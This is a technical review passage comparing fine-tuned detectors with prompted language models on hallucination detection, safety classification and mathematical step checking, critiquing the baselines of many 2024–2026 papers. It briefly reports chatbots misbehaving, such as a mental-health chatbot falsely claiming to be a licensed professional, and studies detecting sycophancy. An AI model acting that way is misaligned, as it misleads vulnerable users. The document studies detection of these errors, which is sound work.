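In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) report an expensive model's score without suggesting that anyone deploy the model. Their small detectors mark errors in mathematical solutions. On flawed solutions from Math-500, a set of competition problems, the 8B version reached an F1 of 64.6, ahead of the prompted 32B model QwQ (55.1) but behind o4-mini (71.4) and GPT-5 (86.7). GPT-5's score is inflated because GPT-5 and o3 wrote the test labels. But o4-mini did not help label the test, so its lead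 of about seven points over the 8B detector is not inflated in this way.

### Errors in answers based on tools

Many chatbots call a tool, such as a weather service or a calculator, and then write an answer from what it returns. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for finding mistakes in such answers. In one example, a user wants to convert a colour from one system to another. The tool returns the values 95, 72 and 54, but the answer gives 184, 147 and 115.

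A detector has to sort each answer into one of five classes. The answer may be correct, contradict the tool, add unsupported content, offer an action that no available tool can carry out, or omit something the user asked for. For every kind of error except omissions, the detector must also mark the words that are wrong.

The dataset has 37,135 training items and 11,606 test items, and no dialogue appears in both sets. The researchers created most of the errors by editing correct dialogues, either with software or with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They also collected natural mistakes from four small models. In a check of 500 items, people agreed with the labels 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the class.

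Three general models were tested, first with instructions only and then with five examples, one for each class. The table gives F1 scores for marking which words are wrong and for detecting whether an answer contains any error. The fine-tuned model has only 2 billion parameters.

| Model | Marking, zero-shot | Marking, five examples | Detecting, zero-shot | Detecting, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
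| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 66.1 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.5 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 55.3 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 65.9 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned | 79.0 | not tested | 95.4 | not tested |

In Ivanov and colleagues' table, GPT-4o improved slightly at marking when given examples and the other two models lost at most two points, while GPT-5.4-mini lost more than nine points at detection. Yet they write nearly the opposite, that examples sharply reduced every model's score for marking and left detection broadly similar. Either way, examples didn't help here as they had in the study by Seo and colleagues.

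The prompt may be part of the reason, because it defines one type of error differently from the dataset. In the dataset, an offer such as "Would you like me to book a table?" is an error only if no available tool can do the booking. The researchers added similar offers to correct answers, along with tools that could fulfil them, so that a detector couldn't rely on the phrase alone. But the prompt tells the model to flag any unsolicited offer that isn't based on a tool result or a user request. A model that follows it would wrongly flag many of those correct answers.

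The five examples probably reinforce this mistake. One labels an offer at the end of the answer as an error, and none appears to show an acceptable offer. The fine-tuned model, however, could learn the dataset's actual rule from thousands of cases. So the prompted models in this comparison had the wrong label convention, whereas in most other comparisons they only lacked the right one.

The faulty definition can't easily explain the whole gap. The prompt correctly defines answers that contradict the tool, yet the zero-shot models scored about 55 at detecting them, while the small fine-tuned model scored 92.8. False alarms on correct answers may have lowered the zero-shot scores here too, but a difference of nearly 38 points suggests that training taught the small model more than the correct definition.

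The detector may have learned some patterns specific to the way the researchers made the errors. They found and removed two such shortcuts. In 99% of the answers with an impossible offer, the last sentence had begun with "Would you like", and answers with added content had been noticeably longer than correct ones. Other traces of the editing may remain, and a model trained on the same kind of edits would be the most likely to use them.

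The marking scores cover only the answers for which a model had named the right type of error, so each model's score comes from a different set of answers. The detection scores are a better basis for comparing the models, and the fine-tuned model's lead is larger there.

Qwen3.5-2B did much less well when fine-tuned on four other collections of model errors, including RAGTruth. These versions scored between 34 and 47 at marking errors, well below all three zero-shot models, although the RAGTruth version beat those models at detection with 72.0. A buyer without labelled data from the target task would therefore have to choose between a prompted model that marks errors better and a trained one that may detect them better.

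These results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024. GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 are newer, but the first is a reduced version of a larger model and the second is an open model. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to help check the test labels but didn't test it as a detector. The three tested models also scored within 2.3 points of each other with the zero-shot prompt despite their different ages, which suggests that the prompt may have limited the scores more than the models' ability did.

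The baseline supports only the claim that a small model trained on this dataset does much better than these three models with this prompt. It doesn't establish Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that effective detection requires such training. To test that conclusion, they would need to correct the definition, include an example of an acceptable offer and run a current frontier model.

### Mental-health chatbots and mismatched F1 scores

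*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) examined replies from mental-health chatbots for hallucinations, such as an invented medicine, and omissions, such as failing to give a crisis line to someone who talks about self-harm.

The detector has two stages. A general model first rates each reply on 15 features, including how plausible the named entities are, how much the reply hedges and whether its tone is professional. It also gives the reply overall scores for hallucination and omission. An ordinary statistical classifier, trained on human-labelled replies, then turns these 17 numbers into a verdict.

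The paper's trained detector reached an F1 of 0.717. Automatic prompt optimisation raised a prompted model's score from 0.400 to 0.453, but the paper doesn't name the model. GPT-5 reached 0.516 with eight examples, but on a different dataset. The results are more mixed when sorted by dataset and type of error.

| Dataset and error | Trained detector | Prompted model, no examples | Prompted model, best number of examples |
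|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset, hallucinations | 0.717 | GPT-4o: 0.126 | GPT-4o: 0.163 (two) |
| Kaggle dataset, hallucinations | 0.849 | GPT-5: 0.230 | GPT-5: 0.516 (eight) |
| New dataset, omissions | 0.637 | GPT-5: 0.678 | GPT-5: 0.700 (two) |
| Kaggle dataset, omissions | 0.591 | GPT-4o: 0.606 | GPT-4o: 0.664 (six) |

The trained detector's advantage on hallucinations is larger than it first appears, because GPT-5's score of 0.516 should be compared with the detector's 0.849. On omissions, however, the prompted models outscored the detector on both datasets, even without examples.

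The researchers say examples had a limited effect on hallucination detection, but GPT-5's score more than doubled, rising at every step from zero to eight examples (0.230, 0.280, 0.394, 0.445 and 0.516). Nothing in these scores suggests that eight is the limit, and the researchers had hundreds of labelled replies they could have used as further examples. They didn't test GPT-5 with examples on hallucination detection in the new dataset. The models they did test there all date from before 2025 and hardly improved.

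### What the F1 scores hide

All the results in the table come from test sets with about equal numbers of good and bad replies. On such a set, a judge that flags every reply gets an F1 of 0.667. Both of the detector's F1 scores for omissions are below that, and GPT-5's 0.700 is barely above it, so these scores can't show which system is better at finding omissions. The detector does have some ability to find them, since its accuracy on omissions in the new dataset was 64.5%, and flagging every reply would give 50%.

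Real chatbot replies have a very different mix. In the new dataset, only 87 of 4,418 replies (2%) contain a hallucination. Hussain and colleagues write that their detector achieved 0.717 under "this realistic imbalance", but their other results are inconsistent with a 2% rate. The detector caught 67.3% of the hallucinations, 76.7% of its alarms were correct and its overall accuracy was 75.1%, which is possible only if close to half of the test replies contained a hallucination.

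If its error rates were the same on all 4,418 replies, the detector would catch about 59 of the 87 hallucinations and wrongly flag about 885 good replies, which would lower its F1 to about 0.11. GPT-5, prompted with no examples, has an F1 of 0.15 in the paper's main comparison, but apparently on data where hallucinations were rare, so comparing that score with the detector's 0.717 is meaningless.

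The detector still has higher balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the proportion of hallucinations in the data, scoring about 0.73 to GPT-5's 0.56. It catches far more of the hallucinations but raises many false alarms. That tradeoff may be right for a service whose operators worry about harmful advice and can afford human reviewers.

The prompt optimisation experiment has a similar problem. A program called MIPRO rewrote the prompt over 50 rounds and raised F1 from 0.400 to 0.453. The researchers conclude from this that prompting alone can't match their features. But they also report the area under the ROC curve, which needs no cut-off between good and bad replies. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. The optimised prompt raised this from 0.629 to 0.757. The best detectors built on different general models ranged from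 about 0.63 to 0.80 on the same measure, and the one that used GPT-4o's ratings scored 0.737.

The optimised prompt ranked the replies about as well as the trained detector did. Its F1 was low mostly because it flagged too few replies. It caught only a third of the hallucinations, although 80% of the replies it flagged did contain one. A lower cut-off, chosen using some labelled replies, might have removed much of the difference in F1.

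### What the judge's prompt left out

The annotators' definition of a hallucination partly explains why the zero-shot models missed so many. In one reply, a chatbot began "As a licensed mental health professional" and then gave accurate information about a treatment for depression. The annotators labelled this a hallucination because the chatbot had invented a profession for itself. The general model scored the reply 2 out of 10 and called it mostly accurate.

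The general model's prompt defines hallucination at length, listing false facts, made-up entities and invented citations, but never mentions a chatbot posing as a therapist. One sentence or example could have covered this case. The researchers clearly knew that impersonation mattered, because in another experiment they asked three frontier models to rate it separately. A classifier trained on those ratings reached 0.729.

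The expert features may also matter less than the training labels. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B gave each reply a single probability of hallucination, and a classifier trained on that number and the reply's length reached 0.727, slightly more than the 15-feature detector. Even a classifier that used no language model, only counts such as length and hedging words, reached 0.661. All of these systems had access to labelled replies, unlike the zero-shot judge.

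The study is good evidence that a zero-shot judge with a generic definition misses most hallucinations of this kind, and on the Kaggle dataset the detector's lead over few-shot GPT-5 is too large to dismiss. But the baseline is too weak to support the broader claim that prompting can't capture the experts' judgement.

Cost doesn't justify leaving out a few-shot baseline here either. The detector needs eight different prompts to rate its features and another for the overall scores, and it runs one of these prompts separately for every factual claim in the reply. Judging a reply directly takes a single call, which could easily cost less even with eight examples in the prompt.

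## Safety classifiers and checkers of mathematical steps

A safety classifier decides whether a message breaks a policy, and a step checker looks for the first mistake in a mathematical solution. Both tasks are very different from checking a claim against a document, so they are a useful test of whether the pattern from fact-checking holds elsewhere.

Safety classification also seems to depend more on convention than checking mathematical steps does. Under Meta's policy for its classifier Llama Guard, a reply to someone who expresses an intent to self-harm is inappropriate unless it links to health resources, even if it is entirely supportive. A model couldn't guess that rule from the reply, but one labelled example could convey it. A step that gives 7 × 8 as 54, however, is wrong under any labelling policy. If examples mainly convey labelling conventions, they should help more with safety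 than with mathematics, but this is only a hypothesis and the evidence on it is indirect.

### Llama Guard and GPT-4

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to classify both users' messages and chatbots' replies. Meta's red team, which normally looks for weaknesses in models, labelled 13,997 pairs of messages and replies under a policy with six categories of harm. Three quarters of the pairs went into the training set and the rest into the test set.

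GPT-4 was the only general model in the comparison, and it had a zero-shot prompt. Llama Guard reached an F1 of 87.2 on messages and 88.4 on replies, compared with 81.6 and 80.1 for GPT-4. On messages, GPT-4 caught more of the violations (94.7% against 86.4%), but only 71.7% of the messages it flagged were violations, compared with 88.0% for Llama Guard. GPT-4 seems to have applied a stricter standard than Meta's labellers. Adding to its prompt a few borderline messages that the labellers had judged acceptable might have corrected this, whereas Llama Guard had already learned from about 10,500 labelled pairs.

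The researchers tested few-shot examples on Llama Guard instead of GPT-4. They used 1,680 messages that OpenAI had labelled under a different policy from Llama Guard's, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between missed violations and false alarms at every cut-off. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own policy and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised this to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's moderation classifier. The examples included safe messages that were easy to mistake for violations. The few-shot prompt may also have described the categories more fully, so the examples may not explain the whole gain.

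A comparison with the base model was less informative. On ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, Llama 2 7B gave only malformed answers to a zero-shot prompt, and Inan and colleagues recorded its score as zero. That score doesn't show whether the model could recognise a toxic message. Examples in the prompt often correct the format of answers, so a few-shot score would have been a much better measure of what further training added.

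### Classifiers that read the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier learns a policy's rules from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the policy itself, and must be retrained when the policy changes. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 120 and 20 billion parameters, instead take a written policy along with each message and reason about how it applies. They are also fine-tuned, but to apply policies in general rather than one particular policy.

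OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with the models they were built from and with gpt-5-thinking, a frontier model of that year. Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model, uses the same approach as the safeguard models.

| Model | Several policies at once, accuracy | OpenAI moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
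|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The scores in the first column are low because a model gets credit only if its verdict is right under every policy in the prompt. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score 47%.

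Training added 11 to 14 points on this internal test but only 2.5 to 4 points on the two public sets. This may be because the training rewarded agreement with OpenAI's experts, which could have taught the models how those experts apply a policy as well as how to read one. The larger safeguard model scores three points higher than gpt-5-thinking on two of the tests and slightly lower on ToxicChat. OpenAI doesn't state whether the policies contained worked examples, so we can't tell from these scores whether a few would have closed the gap.

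OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on "tens of thousands of high-quality labeled samples" can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth training for complex risks. This is believable, since it makes OpenAI's own release look worse, but OpenAI doesn't say how large the advantage is or whether gpt-oss-safeguard was given any examples. It recommends using a model that reads the policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, for new kinds of harm or where labelled data is scarce.

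### When the labels follow another policy

A year later, a trained classifier outperformed gpt-oss-safeguard in a much larger comparison. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that scores each message in 14 categories of harm without reading a policy. Its training data were 60,361 records labelled by a jury of language models and another 106,978 scored by a larger classifier. The researchers put their written policy in the prompts of gpt-oss-safeguard, the general models and Shieldstral, a small classifier from Mistral, but describe no worked examples in these prompts.

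The table gives F1 scores for harmful items, first on the developers' own benchmark and then averaged over public benchmarks. "Filtered" refers to public items whose labels fit the Iris policy.

| Model | Own, requests | Own, replies | Public requests, original | Public requests, filtered | Public replies, original | Public replies, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8 | 89.0 | 81.6 | 94.1 | 82.0 | 93.3 |
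| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5 | 80.3 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 77.8 | 93.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7 | 81.3 | 77.9 | 94.2 | 78.1 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1 | 78.6 | 76.7 | 93.5 | 78.1 | 93.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 74.7 | 64.7 | 69.0 | 86.2 | 72.4 | 86.8 |
| Shieldstral 3B | 73.5 | 71.0 | 81.9 | 87.4 | 85.3 | 90.4 |

On the developers' own benchmark, Iris is level with the best general model on requests and nearly eight points ahead on replies. A panel of language models, different from the training jury, labelled those replies, but Iris may still have learned labelling patterns that such panels share.

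The public benchmarks are more informative about differences in labelling conventions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash judged every item against the Iris policy, and the researchers removed the 16% where both models contradicted the original label. Nearly nine in ten of the removed items were labelled "harmful", so the public datasets are mostly stricter than the Iris policy. Without those items, the general models gain 15 to 17 points and match Iris.

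The filter favours the two models used to run it, because it removes items on which both would otherwise be marked wrong. But Qwen3.8-27B was not used in the filter, and its score on requests rose just as much, from 76.7 to 93.5. A large share of the apparent errors on the original labels therefore came from applying one policy to labels that follow another. Giving the general models a few examples from each public dataset and scoring them on the original labels would test this further, but Ovalle and colleagues don't report doing so.

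Shieldstral scores highest on the original public labels but falls behind the general models after filtering, even though its prompt also contained the Iris policy. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports about 54.1 million training samples. The model may have learned the stricter conventions of public safety datasets and kept applying them regardless of what its prompt required.

Training helps Iris catch more violations at a low false-alarm rate, which few-shot examples might not do. A team with few human reviewers needs a cut-off that flags at most 5% of safe items. At that limit, Iris catches 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful replies. The best rivals in the main comparison catch 66.1% and 65.7%, though Qwen3.8-27B catches 70.6% of the requests when it reasons less. Reasoning models tend to give scores near 0 or 1, so a stricter cut-off misses many real violations. Iris also needs at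 most a fifth of the general models' computing. But all seven rivals were open models, so the study doesn't compare Iris with the closed frontier models of 2026.

### A written policy or a set of examples

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave the same general models either a written policy or past decisions to imitate. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand. One prompt contained Bluesky's policy and detailed rules, about 3,000 words in all. The other contained ten typical examples of each label and ten safe posts.

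The table gives F1 scores on a random sample of posts and on posts that Bluesky had not flagged but that closely resemble ones it had.

| Model | Random, policy | Random, examples | Similar to flagged, policy | Similar to flagged, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

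For these models, the policy prompt and the examples prompt worked about equally well. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful, so differences on that sample mean little. Both prompts did better than short label definitions alone. One would expect these results if the policy and the examples convey much the same information, though several weaker open models got less from the examples.

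The examples were at a disadvantage because they came from Bluesky's own moderation decisions, while the test labels came from the researchers. The researchers judged 16% of a sample of Bluesky's flagged posts to be safe, so some of the examples were probably labelled by a different standard from the test set. Because many contained images, the examples also nearly tripled the cost of running Gemini and multiplied the cost of running GPT-5.6 by 32. The main comparison doesn't include a prompt with both the full policy and the examples, which might have done better than either alone.

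Majumdar and colleagues also tested two specialised safety classifiers on the same posts. Llama Guard 4, a 2025 successor to the original, reached an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts with its built-in policy and 0.24 with Bluesky's. Llama 4 Scout, the general model they treat as its base, reached 0.44. Shieldstral, the other classifier, reached 0.13, compared with 0.35 for Mistral. This second gap doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the Mistral model they list has 24 billion parameters and Shieldstral was built from one with 3 billion. The researchers also ran Shieldstral separately for ten kinds of harm and flagged a post if any result passed the cut-off, which gave it ten chances to flag a harmless post. It flagged 34% of the random posts, and a higher cut-off might have helped a good deal.

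Even so, both classifiers were trained mainly on chatbot safety data and did badly on social media posts. A fixed policy can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of conversation. In *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests to agents doing professional work, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b detected 50.5% of the requests with a custom policy, while Qwen3Guard detected 10.9% with its fixed policy.

A frontier model can also be stricter or more lenient than a benchmark's labels. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents an 8B classifier that reads a user's policy. The classifier beat GPT-5.2 by at least five F1 points on one benchmark, AdaptiveSafety, but lost to it on another, DynaBench. GPT-5.2's published scores imply that it was too strict on AdaptiveSafety, where it wrongly flagged about 42% of the safe items, and too lenient on DynaBench, where it wrongly flagged only about 9% but missed a quarter of the violations.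 Examples in the prompt might correct such errors, although the two benchmarks could also differ in difficulty.

One result suggests that examples may not help much in safety work. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model trained to return probabilities instead of text, on ten kinds of misbehaviour such as sycophancy and privacy violations. Questions that named the exact behaviour, some with definitions and examples, raised the area under the ROC curve by only 0.006 over a single generic question, which could be chance. That metric measures how well a model ranks cases, regardless of its decision threshold. Jev's threshold was often wrong, and its average probability didn't match the true share of failures. Examples could still help a model set its threshold even if they don't change its ranking. Jev is also a specialised model, so a general one may respond differently.

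### ProcessBench

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the whole answer. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) compared process reward models with prompted general models on 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads.

The verifier has to name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count, since it is hard to decide whether valid algebra on a wrong number is correct. In one example, the task is to find an integer *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then wrongly claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), when the two cosines have opposite signs.

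The score is called F1 but differs from the usual one. It combines the accuracy on solutions with an error, $a_e$, and the accuracy on fully correct solutions, $a_c$:

$$F1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, so a verifier that approves everything scores zero. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o identified the faulty step in 70.0% of the flawed solutions and approved 91.2% of the correct ones, for a score of 79.2.

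| Model | How it was used | Grade school | Olympiad | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | trained on steps | 47.9 | 24.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork 7B | trained on steps | 70.8 | 22.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | trained on steps | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | prompted | 26.8 | 14.2 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 79.2 | 51.4 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | prompted | 88.0 | 57.8 | 71.5 |
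| o1-mini | prompted | 93.2 | 87.2 | 87.9 |

The prompted models won with a simple prompt. Zheng and colleagues say it contained the problem, the solution and the required output format, and they mention no exemplars. The scores for the open prompted models come from majority votes over eight answers. With a single answer, QwQ averages about 49 and falls behind GPT-4o.

Poor training labels hurt the performance of the weaker trained models. Math-Shepherd's labels depend on how often a step leads to the right final answer, but a solution can contain a mistake and still reach that answer. In the hardest of the four sets, annotators found an error in 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer. The Qwen checker was trained on steps that people had labelled and did much better.

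Fine-tuning raised the Qwen model from 19.9 to 56.5, a larger gain than any same-model comparison in the fact-checking studies. But the lower score comes from a zero-shot prompt, with which the model approved nearly every solution. Including a few examples of solutions with errors in the prompt might have led it to approve fewer, so the gain from training could be smaller than 36.6 points.

### Newer results on step checking

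Trained checkers have since improved, but they haven't clearly overtaken the prompted models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, below o1-mini's 87.9. Its score on the same task fell to 37.3 on *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of recent and open-ended problems. The study tested 29 verifiers and found that open ones, with a few exceptions, did worse than closed models.

Human step labels still seem to matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several trained checkers and finds Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall on ProcessBench, a result it attributes to the large number of step labels used to train that model. A checker trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports better results without human labels. Its trained checker beat a prompted judge by 8 to 14 points.

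The prompted baselines have changed much less. *GPRM* (2026) is a November paper on a checker that judges each step in light of the later ones. It lists GPT-4o and o1-mini as its closed judges, with the same average scores as in 2024. Beating either would show little about how a trained checker compares with a current frontier model.

A newer model can still give an unclear baseline. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports an F1 of 9.2 for GPT-5 on grade-school problems, compared with 79.2 for GPT-4o in ProcessBench. GPT-5 approved 97.1% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 4.8% of the flawed ones. It is unclear why GPT-5 scored so far below GPT-4o, and relying on the low score would be unwise until someone explains the difference.

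### Do examples have less to teach about mathematics?

At least one study of step checking did use exemplars. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) adapted an existing few-shot prompt and asked models to find the first error in a student's solution. Every condition included exemplars, and the conditions differed in what information the model was given about the right answer, so the study doesn't measure what the exemplars contributed. Llama 3 70B found the error in 42.5% of one set of solutions without this information, 49.5% with a reference solution and 61.3% with a corrected version of the student's own work.

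That supports the hypothesis, because a model that lacked only the label convention wouldn't depend so heavily on the corrected solution. The 26-point gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini on ProcessBench also supports it, since both had the same kind of prompt. So does the gain of 8 to 14 points by the checker trained without human step labels, since its training didn't directly teach it the annotators' convention.

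But step labels also depend on convention. Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity, and left annotators to judge this using their own expertise. How much a student must justify is partly a matter of taste. When Zheng and colleagues trained their own checker on PRM800K, which has three possible labels for each step, they counted the middle label as correct. LLM-AggreFact, by contrast, counts partly supported claims as unsupported.

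The annotators also disagreed often. Three experts with doctoral-level training judged each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five experts agreed. Difficulty explains some of this, but even among the flawed grade-school solutions that stayed in the benchmark, the first three experts agreed on only 66.7%. People with that training can surely do the arithmetic, so they probably disagreed about which step should count as the first error.

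In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), the prompt for Claude Opus 5.5 tells the model not to count as an error a valid step that builds on an earlier wrong result, or a sound method that differs from the reference. The prompt has no exemplars, though a worked example could convey either rule.

Step checking may therefore depend less on convention than safety classification does, but it still depends on it to some extent. ProcessBench may also understate how much examples can help, because the solutions it discarded are the ones on which a convention would have mattered most. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by running a current frontier model on ProcessBench with and without a few labelled solutions in the prompt. They could then compare the gain on items where the first three experts agreed with the gain on items that needed a fourth or fifth expert.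 If the examples mostly convey a convention, nearly all of the gain should come from the disputed items.

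## Whether examples still help newer models

A few-shot prompt is a stronger baseline only if the examples help the frontier model, and they may not help models trained to reason at length. These models already work through a problem before answering, so a worked example may add nothing, or may lead them to reason worse than they would on their own. If this is true of the best models of 2026, papers that report only a zero-shot score already use the better prompt, and the complaint against *MiniCheck* and its successors is out of date.

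The evidence for this objection is strong in mathematics and much weaker for tasks that resemble verification.

### Worked solutions in mathematics

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems) and MATH (5,000 competition problems). Every prompt included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and the few-shot prompts also included worked solutions.

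On GSM8K, the zero-shot prompt scored highest once the researchers made the scoring software read boxed answers correctly. The software had originally taken the last number in the output as the answer, so it often misread boxed answers, and eight examples seemed to help. The examples had mainly taught the models to write answers in a form that the software could read. Even examples with the question and reasoning blanked out gave some of the benefit, as long as they kept the phrase "So the answer is".

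The researchers then tried seven ways of choosing eight examples from the training data, from random selection to methods that favour long solutions or a varied set. With the corrected scoring, most results were level with or below the zero-shot prompt. Changing the number of examples raised the GSM8K score by about 0.2 points at best and nearly always lowered the MATH score. Solutions written by stronger models worked better than the traditional ones, and in a few cases they beat the zero-shot prompt.

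Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore examples. One of their results suggests that this is too simple. Llama 3.1 8B made almost the same number of errors on GSM8K with and without examples, but it got only 91 problems wrong in both cases, with another 92 wrong only without examples and 91 wrong only with them. The examples affected this model's answers, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

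Some weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, did improve with examples after the scoring was fixed. None of the models tested had been trained to reason at length. The study used DeepSeek-R1, which had such training, only to write some of the examples.

For reasoning models, the usual source is a remark in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced R1. It lists sensitivity to prompts among the model's limitations, says that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance", and recommends describing the problem and the output format without examples. The paper gives no figures for this remark and doesn't name the tasks. Its main results include one reading test, DROP, with three examples in the prompt. R1 scored 92.2 on it, but the results include no zero-shot score for comparison.

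*From Harm to Help* (2025) later gave reasoning models long worked solutions before problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, and fell further with more examples. Several of these models had learned from R1's reasoning, so an unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain the drop.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found a similar drop on GSM8K with human-written examples. At best, Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, fell from 83.8% to 74.1%, and a Qwen model fell from 88.6% to 83.4%. The drop appeared with each method of extracting the answer, so misread answers probably don't explain it.

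### Why a verdict is different

A capable model can solve a mathematics problem on its own, but it cannot determine by reasoning alone which label convention a dataset's annotators followed.

Even tasks that look factual can depend on such a convention. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) classes sorting news stories by topic as an objective task. The correct label for a story about a broadcaster that gave Republican committees in California $325,000 worth of free air time is "World", and the correct label for one about a Supreme Court case on wine sales between US states is "Business". A model could understand both stories and still choose the wrong topic.

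Most verification combines the two kinds of task. Finding the relevant passage and drawing the right inference depend on the verifier's ability, but deciding how much support is enough depends on convention. That convention can easily go unstated, as in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026). Its prompt defines a hallucination as information "not supported by the article", which leaves open how much a reader may infer. The researchers kept the prompt short because definitions of the term are ambiguous.

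Examples should therefore help more when the difficulty is in setting the threshold for counting a claim as supported than when it is in the reasoning. The results on ClearFacts' source datasets fit this, since the nine examples did little for CoverBench, whose claims need the most reasoning. For most of the short claims in LLM-AggreFact, verification depends more on knowing the labelling convention than on reasoning, but reasoning matters more as the claims get harder to work out.

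### Reasoning models on classification tasks

*TextReasoningBench* mainly compares reasoning methods, but it also tests GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B with four examples. The table shows how much the examples change macro F1, in points, when each model answers directly and when it reasons step by step first.

| Task | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, step by step | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, step by step |
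|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | +0.7 | +1.4 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Types of question | +0.8 | +1.1 | −3.5 | +10.0 |
| Sentiment | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +2.2 |
| Irony | +0.8 | +3.2 | +16.6 | +12.1 |
| Sarcasm | +1.0 | +2.9 | +10.3 | +10.1 |

GPT-5.2, a frontier model from December 2025, improved with four examples in all ten comparisons. Some of the gains were tiny, such as three to five more correct answers on 500 questions. But on irony with step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.0%, which removed about a quarter of its errors.

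Guo, Zhang and Qin conclude that examples help GPT-5.2 most on subjective tasks, but this is true only when the model reasons step by step. When it answered directly, examples helped no more on irony than on sentiment. This is a little surprising, because *The Curse of CoT* (2025) suggests that reasoning weakens the effect of examples by putting a long stretch of text between them and the answer. In that study, performance improved substantially when the reasoning came before the examples. Neither paper explains why GPT-5.2 shows the opposite pattern.

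Qwen3-8B gained far more, partly because it started so low. When it answered directly, its accuracy at detecting sarcasm was 32%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Examples raised it to 44%. But they lowered its direct-answer score at classifying question types, so a large average gain doesn't guarantee a gain on every task.

R1 itself has improved with examples. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, Huang and Wang (2025) asked it and GPT-4o to sort about 550 Amazon reviews into five levels, from "strongly negative" to "strongly positive". The line between "positive" and "strongly positive" is a matter of labelling convention.

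| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, accuracy | 76.8 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 82.6 |
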